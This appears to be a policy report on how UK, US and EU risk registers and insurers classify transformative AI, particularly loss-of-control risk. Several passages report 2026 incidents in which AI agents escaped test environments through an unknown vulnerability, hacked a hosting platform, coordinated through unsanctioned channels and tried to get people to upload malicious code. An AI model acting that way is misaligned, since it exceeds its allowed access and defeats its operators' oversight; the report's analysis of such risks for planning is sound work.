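# How national risk registers, company risk registers and insurers handle transformative AI

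## What risk registers do and what transformative AI means

A risk register is a list in which an organisation records what could go wrong, how likely each item is, how much harm it would do and who has to deal with it. The glossary entry *Risk Register* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly defines it as "a central record of current risks, and related information". Hospitals, charities and building firms all keep registers, often in a spreadsheet. The most consequential ones belong to governments, large companies and insurers, whose scores help decide where money, stockpiles and staff go.

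A national risk assessment is a government's internal process for judging the most serious risks to the country, and a national risk register is the resulting list, which is usually public. The UK government published its current list, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on 14 July 2026. It is the public version of a government-wide assessment, written for people who plan for emergencies, including those in businesses and voluntary organisations. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), a shorter companion for newcomers, gives the total as 95 risks, including a pandemic, a national power outage and severe space weather.

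Companies do something similar, called enterprise risk management, in which they identify, score, assign and review risks to their own objectives. Large firms usually have many registers, one for each department or type of risk. NIST (2025) describes how the entries in a cybersecurity register can feed a single register for the whole enterprise. Insurers and actuarial bodies also publish lists of emerging risks, which are new or changing risks that are hard to quantify.

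### From a worry to a scored entry

Standards bodies and governments divide risk management into different stages, but the practical tasks are much the same. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find five core stages across the main standards: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. The UK government's manual for the civil service, *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, has four, including monitoring and reporting.

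Assessors first identify a risk and decide whether it qualifies for the register. National registers have an entry requirement. To enter the 2023 British edition, a risk had to threaten substantial harm to safety, security or critical systems at a national level, according to the Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register*. Assessors then write a scenario, because they can't score "flood" without knowing how big the flood is and where it happens. British officials use a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. For river flooding, they assume two weeks of high water in a large urban area, with electricity and telecommunications out for several weeks.

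Next, the assessors score how likely the scenario is within a time window, such as two or five years, and how much harm it would do. In Britain, panels from industry, local bodies, charities and universities then challenge the results. Each entry also needs an owner, a named department or manager who must do something about the risk. Under the Orange Book, responsibility should go to whoever is best able to control it. Finally, the owner reviews the entry as knowledge changes. In the 2026 edition of the British register, officials raised the failure of water infrastructure to the highest impact score after further analysis showed much worse effects on essential services than they had expected.

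The people who compile risk registers know that no list can be complete, so British planners also prepare for consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services. A stockpile or emergency team created for one listed risk may also help in a disaster that nobody listed.

### Scoring a flood

Most registers show their results on a likelihood-impact matrix, a grid with bands of probability on one side and bands of harm on the other. Flood forecasters in England and Wales routinely use a small one. In a statement from the Flood Forecasting Centre (2026), likelihood runs from very low to high and impact from minimal to severe. Localised flooding that affects individual properties and disrupts travel is a "minor" impact. If the forecasters think such flooding very likely, they place it where the "minor" column meets the "high" row, and emergency planners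 can use that cell to judge roughly how worried to be. National registers use the same kind of grid but cover years instead of days, and the British one has five bands on each side.

The bands let readers quickly compare a flood with a terrorist attack, but they lose some precision. Expected loss, the probability of an outcome multiplied by the size of its harm, is more exact. In an invented example, three sizes of flood could strike a town on a river.

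| Flood | Chance in any year | Damage if it happens | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 in 10 | £20 million | £2 million |
| Large | 1 in 100 | £300 million | £3 million |
| Extreme | 1 in 1,000 | £2 billion | £2 million |

The town's expected loss is £7 million a year. The extreme flood, which most residents will never see, contributes as much to that sum as the ordinary one, and a planner who left it out as too unlikely would underestimate the total by more than a quarter. The Environment Agency's *Estimating potential economic costs of flooding* (2026) bases its average annual damages for England on simulated floods of every size, from the frequent to the rare but extreme, and the agency uses these figures to plan its investments.

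Expected loss is only an average. A 1-in-1,000 chance each year of losing £2 billion in one night has the same expected loss as a steady £2 million a year, but the steady loss is manageable while the sudden one might ruin the town. How much that difference matters depends on who bears the loss.

### Whose losses count

If the extreme flood comes, the government has to answer for the £2 billion, the deaths, the closed schools and the families who never move back. The Orange Book describes an inherent role for government in protecting the public and reducing risk to a tolerable level. A company with a warehouse by the river loses the warehouse and some weeks of trade. An insurer pays only for the houses and causes its policies cover, up to their limits. All three could therefore keep careful registers and still record very different impacts for the same flood.

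This reflects two definitions of risk. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the general management standard ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, whether good or bad. The safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people. Ziosi and colleagues use the safety standard for AI because they see protecting human life as the main aim there. A company that follows the broader definition can properly enter "we adopt AI too slowly" as a risk, since a missed opportunity also affects its objectives.

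Under the broader definition, a company measures risks against its own objectives. It cannot lose more than everything it has, so bankruptcy and the collapse of society score about equally badly. Its directors may care very much about the difference, but the score won't reflect it unless the company's objectives include public safety. Policy limits and capital similarly limit an insurer's exposure. Governments have the widest responsibility, though their departments also keep ordinary organisational registers. In the Orange Book, a "principal risk" is one that can seriously affect the organisation's performance or reputation, which is a much narrower concern than the safety of the population.

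### Transformative AI and the outcomes people fear

Transformative AI is AI that would change society on a scale comparable to the industrial revolution. The definition leaves open whether the change is good, so "transformative AI", like "electricity", is not a workable register entry unless someone specifies what would go wrong.

One risk from transformative AI is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes it more broadly as the risk that "autonomous AI systems evade human oversight", which could include a system that evades oversight for an hour before an engineer switches it off. This wording would also seem to cover an incident in July 2026 in which several OpenAI agents escaped their test limits and hacked the hosting platform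 Hugging Face, according to the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from a committee chair. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review backed by more than 30 nations and international organisations, uses a stricter definition. According to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*, it concerns systems that operate beyond anyone's control, where regaining control could be expensive or even impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is, and some call it implausible.

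Loss of control is an event, and the harm that follows could be slight or enormous. A catastrophic outcome is harm on a national or global scale, though proposed numerical thresholds differ. An existential outcome is human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Official usage is milder than these definitions might suggest. The British register uses "catastrophic" for its top band of impact, which includes a national power outage, from which a country would recover. A catastrophe can also happen without loss of control, for example if an AI system follows instructions to help someone make a biological weapon.

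### Three kinds of AI risk

Registers often group very different dangers under one heading, AI. The British guide, for example, refers to "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence" as a single long-term challenge. At least three kinds of risk need separating, because they place different demands on the people who score them.

AI can worsen a risk that is already on a register. Attackers can use it to automate cyber attacks, which makes the attacks faster and lowers the skill needed to carry them out, and fraudsters clone executives' voices to trick staff into transferring money. After an attack forced services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline in November 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that its speed and nature suggested the use of AI tools (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Registers are reasonably well suited to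 these amplified risks because each risk already has an entry and an owner, and assessors can raise its likelihood or impact rating as evidence comes in.

AI can also fail in use. A system invents a fact, writes faulty code or gives misleading medical advice, and somebody acts on it. The organisation that deployed the system may then face legal claims, financial losses or a damaged reputation. Such failures can do serious harm, but they happen often enough to leave the kind of record that risk managers and actuaries most want.

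The remaining kind is a catastrophe that advanced AI itself causes, and the central example is loss of control over a very capable system. There are no past catastrophes of this kind to count, and there may be no chance to learn from the first one. Ziosi and colleagues argue that frontier AI, their term for general-purpose systems that can do a wide range of tasks, brings qualitatively new challenges as well as amplifying old risks, while most AI-specific standards date from a time when systems were narrower. Preparing for common consequences may also help less than usual. The Cabinet Office warns that a major incident with AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with little supervision, could move faster and spread wider than the incidents governments are designed to handle.

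An AI system beyond human control would probably do much of its damage through cyber attacks, power failures and other things that registers already contain, so there is some reason to treat it as an extreme case of the other two. But separate entries for those harms would omit the common cause that could set off several of them at once. They would also omit an opponent that, unlike a failed power grid, adapts to the response.

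The International AI Safety Report divides risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. It places loss of control among the malfunctions, alongside smaller failures such as invented facts and bad code. This is sensible as a grouping by mechanism, since in each case the system does something its users did not want, but the category would work badly as a register entry. An assessor who had to give it a single score would have plenty of data on the small failures and none on the large one, so the score would very likely reflect only the small ones.

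AI systems at the end of 2026 already do long pieces of work without help. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports figures from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models. The length of cyber tasks that AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 the doubling time was under five months, or more than fivefold growth in a year. The strongest models since then have improved faster still. In late November the institute's directors wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, quoted in The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). They said they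 were highly uncertain, but thought that on the current course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them.

A register may be right to give catastrophe from advanced AI a low score or no entry, since its assessors may have considered the risk and judged it improbable. But they may never have assessed it, because the risk failed the entry requirement, the scenario left out the extreme version, the time window was too short, or the scale did not extend to harm that large. The questions are whether these instruments understate the risk and, if so, at which step.

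## How the United Kingdom's register classifies AI

Britain's register has no entry for an AI system that escapes human control. AI appears in it only indirectly, as something that makes other listed risks worse. Officials also treat AI as a long-term trend, which they analyse in a separate document.

### From the classified assessment to the public list

The public register is the external version of the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified document for government departments and local emergency planning bodies. According to the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025*, officials now run the assessment as a "dynamic" process, so they can add or rescore a risk when the evidence changes.

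The risks officials added in July 2026 include a cyber attack on the water supply. Officials identify candidate risks by consulting experts in government departments, the devolved governments, universities and industry. A department or other public body then takes ownership of each risk and scores it.

The owner needs a reasonable worst-case scenario. Under internal guidance that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) has published, this must be a "challenging yet plausible manifestation of the risk" and rest on background information such as intelligence reports, datasets or historical precedent. Every risk gets one, so that officials don't compare the best case of one risk with the worst case of another. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes the water scenario, in which a hostile actor gets into the computers that control a water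 company's equipment and plants destructive software. The company can no longer see or control its systems, and recovery could take several months.

Next the owner estimates the likelihood, meaning the percentage chance that the scenario happens at least once within the time window. The window is two years for malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyber attacks, and five years for everything else, because malicious threats can change much more quickly. The owner uses data, models and expert analysis to estimate the likelihood of a flood or an industrial accident. For an attack, analysts judge whether anyone intends to carry it out, whether they could, and how vulnerable the target is, then combine the three judgements into one percentage.

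Likelihood and impact each get a score from 1 to 5, on separate scales.

| Score | Likelihood within the window | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The likelihood bands come from the 2026 guide. The thresholds for deaths and cost come from the 2025 edition, and the figures Infosecurity Magazine gives for a "moderate" impact in 2026 match them.

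The likelihood bands and the death thresholds both rise roughly fivefold at each step. The top death band starts at just over 1,000 deaths and has no upper limit. The top likelihood band starts as low as 25% because everything on the list is fairly unlikely. Because the register uses two time windows, risks with the same likelihood score can have different annual rates. If the danger is constant from year to year, a 5% chance over five years is about 1% a year, while a 5% chance over two years is about 2.5% a year.

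Officials score the impact of each risk from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions of harm: human welfare, behaviour (including public outrage), essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. They then combine the scores into one number, giving the most weight to the most severe consequences. They mainly count harm inside the UK, even when the event happens abroad.

Outside specialists then challenge the owner's work by pointing out uncertainties, inconsistent scores and missing evidence. For the 2023 edition, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, some expert groups covered a theme such as cyber, others covered a type of impact, and one looked at the effects on vulnerable people. Officials also rate their confidence in each score, and the register shows the uncertainty as lines extending from a dot on the matrix. The register gives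 the water attack a likelihood of 5–25% and a moderate impact.

The July 2026 edition contains 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios. Officials leave some highly sensitive subjects out of the public version and merge others into groups, each shown on the matrix at the average of its members' scores. An AI scenario could therefore be in the classified assessment but not in the public one.

### AI as a chronic risk

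The register covers acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response. The government classifies AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance. The register last included chronic risks in 2020, but the 2025 edition briefly discusses AI in a passage about them. Its two examples of possible harm are more misinformation and disinformation, and weaker economic competitiveness if the country handles AI badly.

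The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in 2025, discusses AI more fully. It covers 26 risks and gives none of them a likelihood or impact score. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science wrote it together. They reviewed the literature on each risk and asked officials and academics to challenge their interpretation. They then used workshops and existing government scenarios to explore how each risk might develop, and mapped its connections with other risks. This approach should suit a risk with no track record, because it doesn't depend on knowing how often something has happened.

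The AI entry is four pages long and concentrates on frontier AI. It lists biased outputs, poisoned training data, problems with privacy and copyright, disinformation, fraud, child sexual abuse material and easier cyber attacks. It also covers the disruption that automation is expected to cause in a range of industries, a possible fall in tax revenue, inequality and energy use. The longer-term uncertainties it lists are how many jobs will disappear and whether countries will enter an AI arms race, which would make it harder to agree on how to manage misuse. Bioweapons appear only in one line of a diagram, which links AI to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, classed in the register as an acute risk.

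The entry does not cover loss of control. It comes closest in a remark that rapid advances could outpace safety measures, but it does not describe what would happen then. The harms it does describe come from people misusing a system, a system producing bad results, or a system changing the economy.

The same document includes advice for organisations that want to run their own workshops. Facilitators should steer the group away from overly utopian or dystopian views, on the grounds that the future will most likely be a mixture of good and bad. They should also avoid rejecting anything as too improbable at the start. Steering away from extreme views is sensible for most trends, such as an ageing population, but it could lead a group to neglect the most important part of a risk that matters mostly because of its extreme outcomes. It is unclear whether anything like this affected the government's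 own AI entry.

The entry has also aged quickly. Its examples of what AI can do are generating content, passing exams and making images from text, and about half of its references date from 2023. The government calls the analysis a snapshot and plans a new one before the end of this Parliament, which could last until 2029. AI changes month by month, but officials revise the document containing its main entry only every few years. They can update the one that covers floods at any time.

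AI also affects the register's acute entries. According to the UK government's guide, risk owners must provide evidence at every update of how chronic risks, including AI, interact with acute events and make them worse. The owner of the water scenario, for example, must consider how attackers could use AI.

This requirement can correct the score of a listed risk, but it is unlikely to produce a new entry, because owners only have to consider how much AI adds to the risks they already have.

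### The science department's own register

In February 2026 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked whether the next edition of the national register would include loss-of-control scenarios. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis made no commitment to add them. He replied that AI was already in the 2025 register as a chronic risk and in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had its own AI risk register, which did include loss-of-control scenarios (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026, on Parallel Parliament, a website that reproduces parliamentary questions). The national edition published that July had no entry for loss of control.

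So the government had considered the risk and recorded it, but a specialist register mainly helps officials compare AI risks with one another. The national assessment, which local emergency planners work from, puts risks from different departments on the same scales so that ministers can weigh a pandemic against a power cut. If loss of control is only in the specialist register, it is not part of that comparison.

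Ministers have since reorganised the departments, and by October 2026 science came under a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. That month the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), said at Imperial College London, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, that the prime minister had given the post a seat at the cabinet table. This gives AI risk a more senior advocate. The reorganisation also makes it important to settle who looks after the AI register, because a risk without a current owner can easily go unreviewed.

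### Could a sudden loss of control count as acute?

The government separates acute and chronic risks for practical reasons. Emergency planners need a list they can use, and chronic risks usually call for changes in policy or strategy. Officials also find estimates of probability and impact less effective for problems that are "systemic and enduring". The separation makes sense for many of the 26 chronic risks, such as a shortage of skills, which an emergency team can do little about.

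Climate change, however, appears in both systems. The chronic analysis covers the trend, and the floods, heatwaves and wildfires it worsens have acute entries. AI could be classified the same way, with society's growing dependence on AI as the chronic risk and a sudden loss of control as the acute one, if such an event met the conditions for an acute risk.

Small incidents from the summer of 2026 suggest that an AI risk could be a discrete event. In September, Narayan told Parliament about incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). In one case, an agent used a previously unknown vulnerability to break out of an isolated test environment. In another, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days through channels they were not meant to have. Some agents tried to get real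 people to act for them, for example by uploading malicious code.

Narayan also cautioned against reading too much into these cases, because all of them arose in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced, and existing security measures with thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. An assessor could fairly use this to argue for a low likelihood. It is a weaker argument for leaving the risk out, because the register has a band for risks with less than a 0.2% chance.

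The guide also describes acute risks as "time bound". A serious loss of control might not be, since people by definition can't readily end it. Taken literally, the condition would cover an incident that engineers contain in a day but not one they never contain. Officials are more flexible with other risks, and their pandemic scenario involves several years of extra demand on health and social care.

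Parallel Parliament's *Climate Change* (2025) reproduces an October 2025 answer about climate tipping points in which Jarvis described acute risks more strictly, as events "likely to occur over the next two-five years". That can't be the real test, because it would exclude most of the register.

The 2025 register distinguishes a wildfire from a chronic risk because a wildfire might need an emergency response. The government's own actions suggest that a loss of control over AI would need one too. It has committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to build a capability for responding to incidents with AI agents. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber security agency, is working with the AI Security Institute on what that response should be.

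The scenario is harder because there is no past AI catastrophe to draw on, and a version that a sceptical panel would accept as plausible might leave out the outcomes people fear most. But officials have worked with thin evidence before. Their scenario for "Disease X", a pandemic from a pathogen that nobody has yet identified, assumes that up to half the population falls ill, though they could draw on earlier pandemics for that. They also published the new entry for a widespread digital failure, despite being much less certain about it. Infosecurity Magazine reports a likelihood anywhere from 1% to over 25% and an impact from moderate to catastrophic.

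The register's division of risks into malicious and non-malicious creates a more awkward problem. An escaped AI agent may behave like an attacker, but analysts estimate the likelihood of an attack partly from the intentions of hostile people. In the summer's incidents, the operators had set a task and had not intended what followed, so an analyst looking for a hostile actor might find none and score the likelihood very low. If officials treated the event as an accident, they would assess it over five years, although AI changes at least as fast as the malicious threats for which they chose a two-year window.

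The same problem affects the register's existing cyber entries. An escaped AI agent could shut off the water as thoroughly as a foreign intelligence service could, but the 5–25% likelihood in the water entry covers only attacks by malicious actors. The chance of an accidental attack by an AI would add to it.

The government's best defence is that officials choose risks to represent the wider landscape, and that their planning for common consequences would also help after an AI disaster. Jarvis added in a March 2026 answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *National Security* (2026), that policy makers are encouraged to identify linked and compound risks at every update. That might catch an AI failure that hit several services at once. These are good reasons to think Britain is better prepared than its list suggests, but more for supplying generators and water tankers than for stopping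 the AI system. The Cabinet Office itself expects that responding to major incidents involving AI agents will take new expertise and capabilities.

Some kinds of loss of control belong in the chronic analysis. If people hand over decisions little by little until they can't take them back, there is no particular day on which an emergency begins. But a sudden escape meets the published definition of an acute risk if officials find it plausible on a national scale, and ministers seem increasingly to think it is. Woollacott reports that on 1 December 2026 Burnham warned that AI could soon operate without human control. That timing is hard to reconcile with the chronic category, which covers challenges that unfold over many years.

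### What the classification changes in practice

Each acute risk has an owner who must quantify it and defend the estimate to outside experts. The register then lists the capabilities needed to respond. The AI entry in the *Chronic Risks Analysis* instead gives example mitigations, including the AI Security Institute and a laboratory for AI security research, with a general caution that such examples may not represent current policy. It does not name a department responsible for estimating the chance of an AI emergency or showing that the country could cope with one.

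Local planners also get less detail about AI than about some other risks. England has 38 local resilience forums, partnerships of emergency services, councils and health providers that write risk registers for their own areas. A forum can use the national scenarios to plan for a pandemic or a flood of a stated size, but it has no comparable scenario for an escaped AI system. A hospital planning for one would want to know how many of its computers might fail at once, how long staff would have to manage without them and whether staff could trust the messages they received. A table of example priorities for the English forums in the UK government's guide mentions cyber security or cyber resilience for two of them and AI for none, although the table is only illustrative.

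Emergency exercises also depend on scenarios. The government tests its plans through a National Exercising Programme, and the people who design an exercise must decide what has failed, where and for how long. The register's acute risk entries give them a starting point. The chronic risk analysis has scenarios too, but they are for testing policies over years, which is too long for an emergency team to rehearse. Officials could still write an AI exercise from scratch if someone requested one.

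The assessment influences what the government does. In its report on carrying out the resilience action plan, the UK government (2026) says its risk assessment highlights the conflict in the Middle East and the country's dependence on global supply chains. To counter these risks, the government is speeding up its Home Defence Programme, which combines military and civilian planning.

The government has prepared for AI incidents differently. The £115 million came through the Defence Investment Plan, and ministers announced the work on responding to AI agents in October, after the summer's incidents. They are also considering how to identify and report near misses. The chronic label has not prevented the government from acting. But a register is most useful when it prompts people to prepare before anything goes wrong, and much of this work came after the first escapes.

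Because the assessment is now dynamic, officials could add an AI entry without waiting for another edition. They would have to assign it an owner, agree on the worst version they consider plausible and decide whether an escaped AI system counts as an accident or an attack.

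## How other governments classify AI

British officials keep AI out of their main register because they regard it as a trend rather than an event. Other governments use different rules to classify risks, and a catastrophe caused by AI can qualify under one rule but not another. The United States has tried two very different rules since 2022.

### The US law that named AI

In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which lists six hazards: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. Because the law itself names AI, nobody had to show that an AI catastrophe had happened before or would arrive suddenly. Congress told the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment of the risks these hazards pose over the next 30 years, including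 scenarios with very low likelihoods. It also called for a strategy to protect civilians in a catastrophe and an exercise to test that strategy.

The Department of Homeland Security commissioned *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) from a research centre run by RAND, a US policy research organisation. The assessment reviews the unclassified literature on each hazard and counts a risk as globally catastrophic if it could significantly harm or set back human civilisation on a global scale. Its findings are advice to the department, not official policy, and it does not assign each risk to an owner as a register would.

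They describe two ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe. It could amplify existing dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. It could also destabilise governments, economies and critical infrastructure, and possibly leave humans disempowered. Their chart of hazards lists AI's effects on existing risks separately from "unaligned artificial general intelligence", a system with broad, human-like abilities whose goals conflict with what people want. The British guide's single AI heading does not separate amplified risks from a catastrophe that AI itself causes.

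The six hazards differ greatly in how much anyone can say about their likelihood.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supervolcano | About 1 in 15,000 each year | Geological record, with gaps |
| Asteroid or comet about 3 km wide | Once in about 10 million years | Geological record and astronomy |
| Warming of more than 4°C | Under 1% | Observations and models, weaker for later decades |
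| Nuclear war | From negligible to over 80% this century | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
| Pandemic | Natural pandemics expected to increase | Strong for natural pandemics, thin for engineered ones |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain", no figure | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

Deep uncertainty means that experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them. For AI, Willis and colleagues add that the likelihood depends on what people decide about safety and use. They could not say with confidence how much the risk from AI would change over the next decade, though they thought global catastrophic risk as a whole was likely to rise.

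Willis and colleagues argue against relying on probabilities partly because they would have little confidence in a figure from any source for the foreseeable future. Analysts who lack data can question experts in a structured way and turn the answers into a distribution, but Willis and colleagues think this would probably fall short for very new or poorly understood risks. The group also objects to using such figures to compare risks. The estimate for supervolcanoes comes from geological evidence and the one for AI would come from opinion, so a table ranking the two by expected loss would, in their words, "submerge more information than it would reveal".

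They instead asked the same questions about every hazard: how it could unfold, what harm would follow, what people could do, and how good the evidence is. Planners can then see which stages of a hazard are well understood and where someone could intervene. For AI, the possible interventions include pausing development until safety protocols exist, keeping humans in charge of decisions in high-risk fields, and being able to roll back a system if it causes harm.

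This is a good argument against ranking the six hazards by a single number, but a weaker one against publishing a range. Willis and colleagues published a range for nuclear war, from almost nothing to more than four in five. It is too wide to set a budget by, but it shows how far the experts disagree. A similar range for AI, clearly labelled as opinion, would have done the same. Without one, an official who has to divide money between hazards may well favour those with figures. The supervolcano estimate works out at about 0.2% over the 30 years that Congress asked about, and many officials would want to know, even roughly, whether AI is more dangerous than that.

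The assessment is also pessimistic about responding to an AI catastrophe. Under response and recovery, Willis and colleagues mark AI as "not applicable" because the pathways and outcomes are so uncertain. For nuclear war they suggest stockpiling food and medical supplies, and for pandemics developing medical countermeasures faster. As of late 2026, the "not applicable" entry for AI looks hard to defend. The British government is paying for a capability to respond to incidents involving AI agents, and a hospital can practise working without its computers, whatever has disabled them.

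Willis and colleagues advise governments to develop plans and strategies when an assessment has adequate evidence behind it. This could delay planning for AI for a long time. On its own, the rule would put asteroids ahead of AI because astronomers can count them, even though a large impact in the next 30 years is extremely unlikely. Willis and colleagues partly make up for this by also recommending funding research that reduces the uncertainty and adapting planning to uncertainty that no research can remove.

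### A register of "natural and malign" risks

President Trump's *Executive Order 14239* (White House, 2025), issued on 18 March 2025, gave the national security adviser 240 days to coordinate a National Risk Register that "identifies, articulates, and quantifies natural and malign risks" to national infrastructure, related systems and the people who use them. The figures are supposed to inform intelligence agencies, private and state investment, and federal budget priorities, so an entry in this register could affect spending much more directly than a chapter in the RAND assessment.

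The order does not mention AI. Its examples of risks are cyber attacks, wildfires, hurricanes and space weather. If a criminal gang used AI to attack a power company, the attack would clearly qualify as a risk under the order, because it is malign and its target is infrastructure.

A loss of control fits the wording "natural and malign" badly. An AI agent that escapes while carrying out an ordinary task is not a natural hazard, and if no hostile person sent it, it is arguably not a malign one either. British officials have a similar problem when they decide how to score such an event, but their non-malicious category includes accidents. Taken literally, "natural and malign" excludes all accidents, even an explosion at a chemical plant, which the drafters can hardly have intended. Officials could read the phrase broadly enough to include both the explosion and the escaped agent, but someone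 would first have to argue for that reading.

The need for numbers is another obstacle. The government commissioned work on catastrophic AI risk, but the researchers deliberately gave no probability. Anyone filling in the register would therefore have to produce an estimate, find one elsewhere or leave the risk out, and leaving it out takes the least work.

The 240-day deadline passed in November 2025. On 10 March 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reported that the policy documents the order called for were not available. In June the White House published the resilience strategy, about a year after the order's 90-day deadline for it. The strategy refers to the register as still to be implemented. No public version of the register seems to have appeared by early December 2026, although officials may be working with an unpublished one.

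The order also put National Security Memorandum 22, a 2024 policy on critical infrastructure, up for revision or repeal. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, cites the memorandum in describing how the Department of Homeland Security had begun to build its capacity for emerging critical risks. The administration may replace it with something better, but for now it is unclear which federal list a new kind of hazard should go on.

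FEMA already has a tool with a confusingly similar name, the National Risk Index. According to *Disaster Risk* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, GAO, the index compares American counties and smaller areas by their risk from 18 natural hazards. For each hazard, FEMA estimates the expected annual loss in dollars, then adjusts for how vulnerable and resilient the community is. The estimates use frequencies drawn mostly from historical data, so the method suits hazards with plenty of records, such as hailstorms.

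The index excludes AI because it covers only natural hazards, but its method could not handle an AI catastrophe anyway. For something that has never happened, a frequency drawn from history would be zero, and so would the expected loss. If the new register uses this approach, it will need another way to estimate risks that have no historical record. GAO also wanted FEMA to test how much changes in its data and methods alter the scores, and to publish the results. The department disagreed, saying it had no data updates planned.

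The government has good reasons to be strict about what goes on a list. The Congressional Research Service describes how the Department of Homeland Security catalogued the country's critical infrastructure after the attacks of September 2001. Its database grew from 160 key assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and came to include petting zoos and water parks. States had nominated whatever they thought important, without a common standard. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York entered its subway stations separately.

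Officials later judged nominations by their consequences, with thresholds for deaths, economic loss, the length of a mass evacuation and damage to national security. By May 2021 the list had shrunk to 1,404 assets. Some states said they lacked the expertise to work out the consequences of a failure, and several users told GAO that the results were not very useful. But the thresholds kept out the petting zoos without officials having to judge whether a scenario sounded strange, so a similar test is promising for AI.

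### "Realistic assessments"

The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) calls for quantifying risk from "realistic assessments rather than extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". The strategy makes the national risk register part of this approach, so the phrase is the best available guide to which risks officials will include.

The words "fantastical", "speculative" and "extreme" exclude different scenarios. A fantastical scenario cannot happen, so it doesn't belong in a register. A speculative one lacks evidence, as almost any hazard does before it first occurs. An extreme one is very large, which is a poor reason to leave it out, as with the extreme flood in the river town. A supereruption is extreme but not speculative, because geologists have identified 47 of them. An AI agent breaking into another company's systems has not been speculative since the summer of 2026.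 An AI system that nobody can stop is extreme and, so far, speculative, so the test would probably exclude it on both grounds.

Someone who has to choose between a flood wall that will probably save lives within ten years and protection against an event that may never happen could reasonably want a rule like this one. The strategy's main complaint is that disasters cost taxpayers more and more while the government keeps rebuilding the same things. British officials also exclude highly unlikely extremes from their scenarios, and no planner could prepare for every imaginable disaster.

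The strategy offers no procedure for telling a realistic scenario from a speculative one. British risk owners have to defend their scenarios to outside specialists, but an American official could reject an AI scenario as speculative without explaining why. That judgement could also go out of date quickly, and the order requires the register to be revised only every four years. When Trump signed the order in March 2025, many officials would have thought it science fiction for an AI agent to break out of its test environment and hack another company, but this had happened sixteen months later.

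Other parts of the strategy would support including AI. The White House wants the federal government to concentrate on events that no state can manage alone, and to simplify its plans for catastrophic incidents that threaten national or economic security. By that standard, a loss of control over a powerful AI system would clearly be a federal responsibility, since a governor could do very little about it. Yet the strategy treats AI only as something to build and use. It praises the faster construction of AI infrastructure and recommends trustworthy American AI as a way to make the country more resilient.

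The administration has addressed the dangers of advanced AI elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, whose first tasks are to protect national security and military computer systems. The order also directs officials to expand AI-based defensive tools and to extend cyber services to states and critical infrastructure operators. These measures would help against an escaped AI agent as well as a human attacker. But they treat AI mainly as something that makes cyber attacks worse, and don't require anyone to estimate how likely a larger catastrophe is.

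### European rules and lists

The European Commission comes closer to a test based on consequences. In its 2010 guidelines on risk assessment for disaster management, it asks member states to consider hazards that would occur at least once a century on average and do significant harm. They should also consider rarer hazards, such as volcanic eruptions and tsunamis, if the likely damage exceeds 0.6% of gross national income.

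The Commission wrote this rule long before anyone was planning for AI agents, but it suits them better than many newer rules. A national catastrophe caused by AI would easily cost more than €6 billion, so assessors could not dismiss it because they thought it less likely than 1% a year. They would still have to regard it as a genuine hazard, and the rule does not tell them how to estimate its likelihood. Since 2019, EU law has also required governments to tell the Commission how they are preparing for unlikely, high-impact risks, but only "where appropriate", which a government could use to avoid discussing AI.

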